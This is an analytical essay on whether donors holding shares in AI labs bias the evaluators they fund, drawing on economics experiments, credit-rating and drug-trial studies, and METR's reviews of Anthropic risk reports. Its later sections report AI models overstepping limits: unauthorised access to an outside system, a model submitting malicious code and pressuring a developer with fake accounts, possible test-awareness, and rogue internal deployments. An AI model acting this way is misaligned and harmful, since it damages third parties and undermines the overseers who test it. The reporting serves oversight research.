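Lewis, Bardis and colleagues (2012), in *Drawing the line somewhere*, asked 94 students at the University of Bath to roll a die under a cup, where only they could see it, and report the result. The researchers gave Cancer Research UK 10p for each point reported. An honest group would report a six about 17 percent of the time, but 24.5 percent of the students did. After allowing for students who rolled a six but would have lied otherwise, the researchers estimated that 9 percent had lied.

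Another team had estimated that only 2.5 percent lied in a similar game played for personal gain. Lewis and colleagues suggested that helping a charity had given students a justification for lying. But their experiment had no group that played for personal gain, and the other team had offered up to $6. The researchers acknowledged that the students in Bath may have lied more because so little money was involved.

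A later experiment in Singapore included the missing comparison. In *Lying behavior when payoffs are shared with charity*, Chua, Chang and Riambau (2022) recruited 524 people at a university and varied how much of the payment went to a charity the participant chose, which makes it the closest test of the fraction p in the model. Participants rolled a die alone and wrote down the result, and the researchers estimated lying from how many low numbers were missing. If everyone were honest, two-thirds of the reports should be four or less. When charity got everything, only about 60 percent were, which implies that about a tenth of those with a reason to lie did so.

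| Share of payment going to charity | Estimated share who lied, among those with a reason to |
|---|---|
| None | 25 percent |
| 10 percent | 21 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent |
| 90 percent | 29 percent |
| All | 10 percent |

The result for the group that gave everything away is almost identical to the one from Bath, including the 24.5 percent who reported a six. But it now looks like evidence that people lie less for charity than for themselves. The pattern also differs from the smooth change in the model. People who kept a tenth of the money lied about as often as people who kept it all, and lying fell only among those who kept nothing. That drop is large, though the estimates are rough because each group had just over 100 people.

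If donors behaved similarly, an 80 percent pledge like the Anthropic founders' would do little to make them more honest, because they would still keep some of the gain. Giving all the shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna reportedly did, might help considerably. It is unclear whether they kept any shares. Any remaining stake is probably small, but in that case it would matter more than its size suggests.

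A charitable gain may corrupt people more when it comes on top of a personal one. In *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment*, Mokos, Fedor and colleagues (2026) had participants in Budapest, mostly students, play 20 rounds with a partner who was really a computer program. Participants could win money by reporting the same number as the partner. For half of them, a win also produced a small donation to charity, at no cost to them.

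Honest players would match by chance about 3.3 times on average. Without the donation, the median was 3 matches. With it, the median was 4 if the partner seemed honest and 5 if the partner's numbers were suspiciously high. The study was preregistered, but each of the four groups had only 36 people, and the difference was statistically clear only with the dishonest partner.

These results are compatible with those from Singapore, where the charity's money came out of the participant's own payment. Anthropic's matching scheme partly resembles the Budapest game, since the company adds shares that cost the employee nothing. An employee who keeps half of their shares could tell themselves that a higher share price is mostly good for charity.

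Erat and Gneezy's *White Lies* (2012) instead tests lies told to another person. A sender learned the result of a die roll and told a receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number, which determined what both were paid. In one version, each got $20 if the receiver picked the true number and $30 otherwise, so both gained if the receiver believed a lie. About 65 percent of senders lied. In another version, a successful lie cost the sender a little and helped the receiver a lot, and some senders still lied.

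The journal's page for *White Lies* carried no retraction notice as of June 2026, but researchers dispute what the paper shows. Erat and Gneezy concluded that the 35 percent of senders who told the truth disliked lying for its own sake. Vanberg (2015), in *Who never tells a lie?*, argued that the instructions were confusing and that some of these senders may have expected the receiver to pick a different number from the one they named, in which case telling the truth would have seemed more profitable. Vanberg ran two new experiments, with 36 and 40 people, that made it clearer that both players would gain from a lie, and found no evidence that anyone refused to lie on principle. This weakens any defense that relies on a donor's honesty to resist a lie that seems to help everyone.

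The wider literature is divided. *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* (Cartwright, Xue and Brown, 2021) tabulates thirteen studies of lies that benefit both the liar and someone else. Of the nine that allowed a comparison, five found people more willing to tell such lies than selfish ones, and four did not.

Onlookers may not discourage such lies either. *Are liars ethical?* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2014) reports three studies in which people judged those who lied to help others more moral than those who told the truth. A donor who played down a finding to protect money for malaria prevention might therefore get some sympathy from friends who share the cause. The public would have less reason to forgive the donor, since it would bear the risk.

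### Excuses and loyalties

Donors have to judge uncertain evidence, which is unlikely to be as clear as a die roll, and uncertainty can serve as an excuse for selfishness. Exley (2016) tested this in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving* by first finding the donation that each participant valued as much as $10 for themselves. Participants then said how much guaranteed money they valued as much as a lottery that might pay that donation.

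When the guaranteed money also went to charity, participants treated risk to the charity's money much as they treated risk to their own. When they could keep the guaranteed money, they valued the charity's lottery about 10 percentage points lower. They valued it lower even when the charity had a 95 percent chance of getting the donation. They seem to have used a small risk as an excuse to keep money for themselves.

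Ahumada, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Well Excuse Me! Replicating and Connecting Excuse-Seeking Behaviors*, repeated the experiment in Pittsburgh with a different charity and found an effect of 4.7 percentage points, about half the original. They did not confirm a second result, that people also overvalue risky payments to themselves as an excuse to give less. Both analyses were small (57 participants in the original, 56 in the repeat).

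Exley's main result gives defenders some support. Participants used risk as an excuse not to give when they were weighing their own money against an uncertain benefit to others, and a donor who keeps part of the gain faces a similar choice. They did not use risk this way when choosing between two good causes, as a donor who has given all the shares away would be. The comparison isn't exact, because a donor may be much more attached to their own foundation's projects than a student is to a charity in an experiment.

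That attachment matters because people can favour a side even when they gain nothing from it. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) begins with a study of 139 professional auditors, who judged five difficult accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for the investor. The cases were hypothetical, and neither group stood to gain from its answers.

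In the second experiment, 112 paid volunteers acted as buyers, sellers and their agents in the sale of an invented company. The agents first advised their own side. They then gave a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned a bonus if it was close to that of a panel of experts. The panel had valued the company at $14 million. Despite this incentive to be impartial, sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

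The agents knew that their roles had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought they had gone about $0.9 million too high, and buyers' agents about $0.1 million too low. That would explain only about $1 million of the $7.8 million gap between them.

Agents who were paid a flat fee showed no clear sign of being less biased than those who earned more when their side did well. Moore and colleagues interpret this to mean that loyalty matters more than money, and they could be right. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money.

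A third experiment paid all the agents a flat fee and again found a gap between the two sides, this time of $5.2 million. Whether agents had got to know the people they represented made no clear difference. More than half of the agents bet that their private valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were right. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), a group that included some of the same researchers, had earlier called this kind of unawareness "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. They used the term for professionals' failure to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

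An early investor who has sat in on a lab's board meetings, or has spent years defending the decision to invest, may have taken a side much as these agents did. If so, neither giving the shares away nor selling them would restore the investor's neutrality. A donor who has publicly opposed a lab could likewise be biased against it.

### From students to very rich donors

None of these experiments involved anyone giving away a fortune. A student in Bath could add at most 50p to a charity's income by lying, whereas the imaginary donor could protect $350 million. The larger sum is a stronger temptation, but it also gives the donor more reason to think carefully and pay for good advice. A well-known donor caught shielding a lab could also lose a reputation built over decades, while the students were anonymous and would probably never play again.

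The die-rolling studies are the weakest guide to donors because the participants knew the truth and chose to misreport it. Hardly anyone accuses Moskovitz or Tallinn of that. The studies by Exley and by Moore and colleagues are closer, since they show people reaching convenient judgements when the answer is uncertain. The auditors are probably the best comparison because they were experienced professionals working on problems like those in their jobs. Their approval rates differed by only 8 percentage points depending on who they imagined had hired them. The effect could be larger for donors, who have held real shares for years, as have many of their friends.

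## Whether a backer's financial interest reaches the findings in other fields

The people in the laboratory experiments made their own judgements, whereas Moskovitz and Tallinn leave the testing of models to others. Their shares could therefore affect a finding about Anthropic only if their financial interest influenced the evaluators they fund. Nobody seems to have measured this influence among AI evaluators, but researchers have looked for it in credit rating, lobbying, medicine and pollution control.

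### Moody's and the companies its owners had invested in

The nearest parallel is Moody's, which grades bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. It became a separate listed company in October 2000. Over the next ten years, its two largest shareholders were Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, with 16.4 percent on average, and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors, with 6.9 percent. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Berkshire was in much the same position as a donor who supports an evaluator and owns part of the lab it tests.

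Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, compared Moody's ratings with those its main rival, Standard & Poor's (S&P), gave the same bonds. They tested whether the gap changed when the borrower was an important holding of Berkshire or Davis, defined as at least 0.25 percent of the shareholder's portfolio for a year. Comparing two ratings of one bond rules out many other explanations, since both agencies were judging the same borrower in the same economy.

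Of 9,550 new bonds, 927 came from such companies. Moody's rated these 0.467 notches (steps on the rating scale) higher than S&P did, after allowing for factors such as the borrower's size and debts. Moody's was also about 71 days slower than S&P to make the same downgrade. A Moody's rating one notch higher went with an interest rate 0.26 percentage points lower, and the researchers estimated that a favoured company saved about $400,000 a year on an average bond.

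Several details suggest that the shareholders were the cause. The favour was larger when Berkshire and Davis owned more of the borrower, reaching 0.73 notches for the top tenth of stakes. It was also larger for Berkshire's companies than for those of Davis, which owned less of Moody's. Moody's did not favour the same companies before it listed its own shares.

Moody's also did not clearly favour the holdings of large shareholders who had owned their stake in it for less than three years. If evaluators behave similarly, a donor whose support they expect to continue would influence them more than one who makes a single large gift.

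The researchers found no evidence that anyone had instructed Moody's to bias its ratings. Moody's would not have needed an instruction, because large investors have to publish their holdings. In Alloway's *Moody's in new conflict of interest claim* (2014), Rajgopal called the evidence statistical and circumstantial, and said the bias might be subconscious or driven by the rated companies. Moody's replied that who owned its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings.

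The study's main weakness is that it cannot show which agency was right. None of the favoured companies' new bonds defaulted within two years, so Moody's may have been fair and S&P too strict. Kedia and colleagues looked for signs that Moody's knew more about these companies, using estimates of default risk and the price of insurance against default. They found none, but that does not prove Moody's ratings were too high.

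Moody's may also have become more lenient for other reasons. An earlier paper by Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou found that its standards loosened relative to S&P's after the listing, especially for large borrowers. The companies in Berkshire's portfolio were probably large, so the before-and-after comparison may partly reflect this general change. The later study allowed for size, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the study relies on two shareholders of a single agency. *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a preprint that estimates what ratings Berkshire's companies would otherwise have received, also finds lasting ratings inflation after the listing, which supports the result but does not add a new case.

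The evidence is weaker for indirect ties. S&P was a division of the publisher McGraw-Hill, and Goldman Sachs counted as a stable large shareholder of McGraw-Hill for only three quarters. The 2015 draft of *Large shareholders and credit ratings* reported that S&P significantly favoured Goldman's holdings, but the published version (2017) mentions only "some weak evidence" that S&P favoured McGraw-Hill's owners. The Moody's study therefore gives more reason to worry about a direct, long-term backer than about a shareholder whose money reaches an evaluator through a pooled fund.

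### Nonprofits that commented alongside their donors

Unlike Berkshire, which owned part of Moody's, a donor to METR owns no part of it and can only give or withhold money. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) studies this kind of influence. Before finalizing most rules, American federal agencies must publish the proposed version and consider public comments. Companies and nonprofits both comment, and officials may trust the nonprofits more because those groups have no profits at stake.

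The researchers matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with tax records of grants by the foundations of large American companies. Their sample had 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received at least one such grant and commented at least once. A donation made a nonprofit 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as the company in the following year. This held when the researchers compared each pair of company and nonprofit with itself in other years, so a lasting interest in the same subjects does not explain it.

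After a recent donation, the wording of the two comments was also slightly more similar, by 4.7 percent of a standard deviation. That would move a typical pair from the 50th percentile of similarity to about the 52nd. Comparing each pair with itself over time gave an estimate of 6.1 percent, but it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

In 2010, for example, Bank of America gave $150,000 to the Greenlining Institute, a nonprofit that promotes affordable housing and credit for poorer families and minorities. The next year both warned regulators that a proposed mortgage rule would stop some people from buying homes. The institute had obvious reasons of its own to think so, and Bertrand and colleagues do not accuse anyone of deception.

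The researchers offer two explanations for the general pattern. Nonprofits might change what they say in return for money, which the researchers call "comments for sale". Or a company might find nonprofits that already agree with it and help them speak up. The researchers think the timing of the donations makes the second, kinder explanation less likely to account for the whole pattern, but they do not rule it out. Even if it is correct, officials who did not know about the donation could be misled, because they would think the nonprofit had no connection to the company.

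The kinder explanation, that funders choose groups that already agree with them, is the more worrying one for AI evaluators, because critics already suspect that money goes to groups whose sincere views suit the labs. When a nonprofit that a company had recently funded also commented on a rule, the agency's explanation of its final rule was closer to the company's comment. So choosing whom to fund might affect policy even if every grantee is honest.

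The similarity measure is crude, because two comments can use the same words to make different points. The researchers also scored how negative each comment was, and donations had no detectable effect on whether the two scores matched. They took this as evidence that nonprofits were not using similar language to oppose their donors, but they also did not find nonprofits moving closer to their donors in tone.

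The study also leaves out companies' direct gifts and their executives' large gifts because the researchers could not trace them, so it provides no evidence about personal giving, which is what matters for Tallinn and Moskovitz. Most of the giving it does cover was probably harmless. In a companion paper, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand and colleagues estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated.

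### Drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer

Medicine has far more evidence about funding and bias, but the funder there is usually the company that sells the product. The closest equivalent in AI is a lab paying for its own evaluation, as Anthropic does with Accenture.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to find that the product worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first finding and low for the second. They had too little evidence to say whether sponsorship affected how studies reported side effects.

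The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of study design, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. However, their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, said in the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017) that researchers had no validated way to detect "these subtle but systematic biases". Checking that an AI evaluator's methods are sound might similarly fail to show whether its conclusions are too generous.

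The review's main weakness is that it compares studies of different products. Manufacturers may sponsor trials of drugs that they already expect to work, or choose weak competitors to test them against. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs that had different funders. For example, Wyeth alone funded fourteen trials that compared its antidepressant Effexor with Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. It did better in only one of three trials with other funding.

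Across all the drugs Oostrom studied, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of this difference arose because sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the difference shrank when unpublished trials were included. Oostrom found no sign that sponsors had chosen favourable doses, patients or trial lengths, though they could have influenced the design in ways the data did not capture.

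The effect of sponsorship was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance. Other rules and habits were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. But it does make an unwelcome result harder to hide, because other people can see that the trial took place.

This evidence gives more reason to worry about labs' influence than about donors'. Anthropic can redact parts of METR's reports, but there is no sign that METR's donors can block publication. An evaluator might still abandon a project because it expected donors to dislike the result. A public list of planned evaluations would make abandoned projects easier to notice.

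### The same auditors under two systems

None of these studies changed the funding arrangement to see what would happen. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that did, in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly audit from an auditor they choose and pay. The rules limited how long an auditor could work for the same factory, and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. But factories and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Taking the measurements properly cost more than that, so some auditors were probably making up the figures.

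The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, so a factory could no longer look for a lenient one. They paid these auditors a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were closer to the college staff's.

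The old system produced badly misleading reports. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, whereas the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with about a fifth of the engineers'. Across all the pollutants, about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard.

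The new system cut these false readings by about 80 percent. Factories also reduced their pollution, mainly those that had polluted most, presumably because they expected the regulator to get more accurate reports and punish the worst offenders.

Nine audit firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to meet the standard if the factory was under the new system, so replacing bad auditors with better ones cannot explain the result. A direct comparison of each firm's figures with the engineers' readings pointed in the same direction, but the sample was smaller and the result could have been chance.

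The same firm could mislead the regulator about one factory and be more honest about another in the same year, which is the best evidence that the funding arrangement can matter more than the character of the people in it. If AI evaluators are similar, a good reputation does not guarantee that they would report the same findings under every funding arrangement, and an evaluator with a bad arrangement might be able to improve without new staff.

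The researchers could not tell which change mattered most, because they introduced the changes as a package. They had too few factories to test each one separately, and thought that some would not work alone. For example, paying auditors from a central pool would do little if factories could still choose lenient ones. There is some evidence about individual changes. Auditors reported more pollution as soon as their pay depended on accuracy, and under the old system, audit firms seemed to become more accurate after engineers had checked one of their factories. But the researchers did not assign either change at random, so this evidence is weaker than their main result.

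We should therefore be careful about using Gujarat to support a pooled fund for AI evaluation. A pool would copy one part of the package, but the lab might still choose its evaluator, and perhaps no one would repeat the evaluator's tests. The money in Gujarat also came from funds the researchers had raised for the study, so the pool did not depend on the factories' owners. The experiment shows what can happen when a company stops choosing and paying its inspector, but it did not test whether the company's shareholders could safely fund the pool.

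### Cases in which the interest did not prevail

Moody's provides a counterexample. In April 2009 it cut Berkshire's credit rating two notches from the top grade (McIntyre, 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*), even though Berkshire was still its largest shareholder. But one downgrade is compatible with a bias that averages half a notch. Berkshire had also been under review elsewhere, and Moody's might have looked foolish if it had done nothing.

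Bertrand and colleagues describe another mixed case. Utility companies gave money to local chapters of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and then asked them to support rules that favoured fossil fuels. This happened often enough that the national office published a paper condemning the practice. The money may have influenced the chapters that received it, but it did not silence the whole organisation.

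Some evidence also supports preferring charitable money to money from the company that makes the product. In a study of more than 500 drug trials, summarised in NEJM Clinician, industry-funded trials were the most likely to report positive results. Nonprofits funded 23 percent of the trials, but half of those also received industry money, so the study does not fully separate the effects of the two funding sources. It is unclear from the summary whether any of the nonprofits owned shares in the drug companies. A study of charities that did would be much more useful here, but such research seems scarce.

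### What is different about AI evaluation

Mission-driven donors have a weaker hold over the people they fund than most of the backers in these studies did. The table compares them.

| Case | Who has the interest | Hold over the people reporting | How others can check the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Shareholders in the agency who also own part of the borrower | Part-ownership of the agency | Other agencies' ratings and later defaults |
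| Comments on regulations | Company that the rule affects | Future grants | No agreed way to mark an opinion right or wrong |
| Drug trials | Manufacturer | Payment, and often influence over publication | Standard outcome measures and other trials |
| Gujarat's old system | Factory under audit | Choice and payment of the auditor | Repeat measurements |
| AI evaluation | Donor with shares in the lab | Future grants | Few settled measures, and often restricted access |

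The donor's financial interest is most like Berkshire's, but the donor's power is closer to that of the corporate foundations in *Hall of Mirrors*. The large distortions in Gujarat arose when the tested company chose and paid the tester. In *Hall of Mirrors*, where funders could only give or withhold grants, the wording of comments changed very little. Any effect of donors' shares on a particular evaluation would probably be small, unless the evaluator depended heavily on one donor. The effect on which evaluators get funded could be larger.

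Mission-driven donors also have different motives. A drug company wants its drug to succeed, and the owner of a polluting factory wants a clean report, but these donors may want evaluators to find dangers. None of these studies looked at funders with that desire, so they can't show how far it would offset a financial interest.

Bias is harder to find in AI evaluation than in these other fields. Researchers could study Moody's because S&P had rated the same bonds, and they could catch auditors in Gujarat because engineers could measure the same smoke. Psychiatric drug trials use standard scales for symptoms. AI evaluators have no agreed measures for the most serious risks, so two competent evaluators could disagree without either being biased.

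Bias may also be more likely when the evidence is unclear. Kedia and colleagues suspected that Moody's would favour its shareholders' interests more when rating complicated securities, which are harder to judge and often have a rating from only one agency. Their evidence was limited, though Alloway reports that they found a similar pattern in securities backed by commercial mortgages. An embedded evaluator's report may also be the only one of its kind.

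## What the evaluators' published findings show

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR conducted five reviews of what Anthropic had written about the dangers of its own models. Each time it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low or very low, but it grew less satisfied with Anthropic's reasons over that period. People who believe METR is independent can cite its criticism, but its repeated agreement with Anthropic leaves room for doubt. To settle the question, we need to know what METR objected to, what Anthropic could remove, and how testers with other funders have treated the same labs.

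### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The October 2025 review covered sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting against its developers' intentions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated this risk very low but not fully negligible, mainly for Claude Opus 4. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It assessed 16 claims, accepted 14 and mostly accepted the other two. Its main disagreement was that Opus 4 might do some misaligned reasoning "instinctually", without writing it out where Anthropic's tests would catch it, though METR thought this unlikely.

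Anthropic cut some technical details from its public report, such as how it trains models and how they differ across generations. METR read the full version and thought the cuts reasonably balanced Anthropic's competitive interests against openness. METR asked Anthropic to summarise what it had withheld on one important point, and Anthropic added some detail.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three and nine. According to METR, Anthropic fixed many of the earlier issues by improving its report. Reviews are meant to prompt such improvements, but without the drafts nobody else can check how many criticisms Anthropic addressed and how many it only persuaded METR to drop.

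Bowman and colleagues wrote that working with METR and an internal review team led Anthropic to substantially revise its account of the threats. Anthropic also changed its training to make its models' reasoning easier to monitor. One of the four authors was Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker that made the 2022 grant to METR's predecessor. A grant that old is weak evidence of pressure, but a careful reader would want to know about it.

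In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic again called the risk very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed. But METR fully accepted only nine of the 15 claims it assessed. It mostly accepted five others and was "uncertain" about the last, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

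METR disagreed with Anthropic on two major points. It argued that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in some tests because it recognised them as tests. It also argued that Anthropic had offered very little evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own, relying mainly on a small survey of its employees.

Anthropic redacted five passages from the public version. METR thought that publishing them would mostly have had downsides for Anthropic and little benefit for the public, although Anthropic could have released part of one passage with little downside. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and some of the answers led METR to drop or soften a criticism. METR marked where this happened. It also disclosed from the same correspondence that one set of experiments had methodological problems, and wrote that this slightly raised its expectation of finding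 uncaught mistakes elsewhere in the report.

Anthropic then revised the report. METR reviewed both versions and recommended that readers use its review of the original. This practice is useful because a lab could otherwise hide a criticism by correcting the report before the public saw it.

METR's agreement in March rested partly on the public having used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. But in January, an early version of the model had gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security test that someone had connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts missed this incident. Staff found it only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

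METR's statement about public use was still true. But METR had been partly reassured by the absence of known problems, and there was a problem nobody had noticed. An evaluator can therefore be too reassured without being biased. The discovery also suggests that METR's requests can bring embarrassing facts to light before it publishes anything.

The May 2026 review was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR did not think the report adequately supported this claim, and would probably have disagreed with it on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had again relied on an employee survey, which METR considered too small and too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that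 AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it.

METR still accepted the conclusion. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do research and development in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated this work in any of them. METR assessed Anthropic's planned changes to the report in an updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and again found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. By August Anthropic had changed its threshold for the automation of AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), but it is unclear whether METR's objections contributed to the change.

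In that August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). METR responded on 20 October with *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

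The evaluators called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could not have given that warning without access to those examples, and an evaluator that wanted to protect Anthropic could easily have left it out.

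Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it redacted nothing, and they changed none of their conclusions in response to its comments. The review appeared six days before Anthropic published its prospectus, when an unfavourable review could have been especially unwelcome. However, the review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. METR had agreed to its terms before becoming an embedded evaluator.

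In November, METR published its first embedded assessment and a review of another part of the August report. METR had seen far more than in October, but this time Anthropic made heavy redactions. The assessment's main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR also published an estimate of 1.4, based on models from all developers, though investors might have preferred to see only the larger number.

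The Associated Press account in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) calls METR "an independent monitoring group". Many people who hear of METR's findings will therefore assume it is independent, so it is more important that the description is accurate.

### Four labs in one report

The softening that METR has acknowledged was for the sake of its relationships with labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and see a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each lab and then a public one about all four. It concluded that AI agents inside the labs could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them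 highly resistant to security measures. METR expected the resistance of such deployments to grow substantially within months.

The labs could not veto the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But each could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information, and could redact or anonymise that information. METR mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, so some interesting supporting details were removed without notice in the text.

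METR said that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies" and that this had affected its judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for resisting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the main assessment. METR still stood by its conclusions. A reader commented below the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluator.

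Leaving out weak and marginal claims is often good editing, so the effect on the findings may have been small. The redactions are more worrying because readers cannot judge whether the removed material was marginal. But this pressure came from the labs' control over access, and METR would have faced it even if none of its donors had held shares in the labs. These reviews contain no comparable evidence of pressure from a donor, partly because METR has much more reason to discuss its dealings with labs in a report than those with donors.

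METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the labs' capabilities or safety. This was probably necessary to get four rivals into one project, but it means readers can't compare how METR treated the same failing at Anthropic and at OpenAI, which would be the most useful evidence on whether it was gentler with Anthropic.

METR's published findings contain only hints about whether it treats Anthropic the same way as other labs. Its questions to Anthropic in the 2025 review resembled a checklist it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, which suggests a similar procedure but not necessarily similar judgement. The *Frontier Risk Report* also drew on an exercise in which an embedded team looked for weaknesses at Anthropic, so in that respect METR had examined Anthropic more closely than the other companies. METR said it hoped to arrange similar exercises with them.

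### SaferAI's grades

SaferAI compares AI labs, and its main funder is reportedly Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. In October 2024, SaferAI lowered Anthropic's mark from 2.2 to 1.9 out of 5, which moved it into the "weak" category with OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had just revised its safety policy, and SaferAI objected that the new version replaced precise commitments with vaguer ones. If Tallinn's stake influenced SaferAI's work, we might expect generous grades for Anthropic instead.

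In July 2025, Time magazine reported that SaferAI had given Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 33 percent, Meta 22 percent, Google DeepMind 20 percent and Elon Musk's xAI 18 percent. No lab did better than "weak". If the two scales are comparable, Anthropic's score fell from 44 percent to 38 and then to 35 in less than a year.

These downgrades are evidence against the suspicion that funding from an early Anthropic investor makes SaferAI lenient toward the company. They do not rule out a milder bias, since Anthropic still came first, and a few generous judgements could produce its lead of two percentage points. But SaferAI mainly grades what labs have committed to do, and Anthropic has published more about its safety policies than most of its rivals, so an impartial evaluator could also have ranked it first.

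SaferAI works from public documents, so it can publish unwelcome grades without a lab's permission. This makes it less dependent on labs than METR is, even though it appears to depend more on one shareholder. Relying on public documents also means that SaferAI can judge what a lab has promised but has little way to check whether the lab keeps its promises.

### Testers with other money

The government funds the UK's AI Security Institute, so its investigation of Claude Mythos 5 shows how a tester without mission-driven donors treats the same lab. The Institute asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software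 project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer into accepting it.

The Institute reported the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic published separate investigations. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about why newer Claude models behaved better. The models might have been better trained, or they might have realised they were being tested. The Institute found that the newer models more often remarked that they were in a test, which lends some support to the second explanation.

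METR had raised the same concern about Opus 4.6 seven months earlier. When a government body and a charity-funded evaluator raise the same doubt, it is less likely that either invented it or that METR's donors made METR ignore it. The confirmation is only partial, though, because the Institute also helps fund METR, and the two could share assumptions even if neither has any interest in Anthropic's share price.

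The Institute's findings also look harsher than METR's partly because the Institute described what a model had done, whereas METR judged whether such models could contribute to a catastrophe. Mythos 5 was one of the main models in the August risk report, so METR was calling the risk low for a model that the Institute had caught attacking a real project. Both findings can be right, because a model can behave very badly and still lack the ability to do catastrophic harm.

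Government testers have interests too. The Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, as was then its standard practice, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. The Institute therefore had a reason to stress the model's conduct over its own test design, while Anthropic had a reason to stress the test design. Readers can compare the two published investigations.

Gray Swan, a security startup, is a commercial tester. In early December 2026 it launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests that includes how often AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The table shows Gray Swan's results beside SaferAI's grades.

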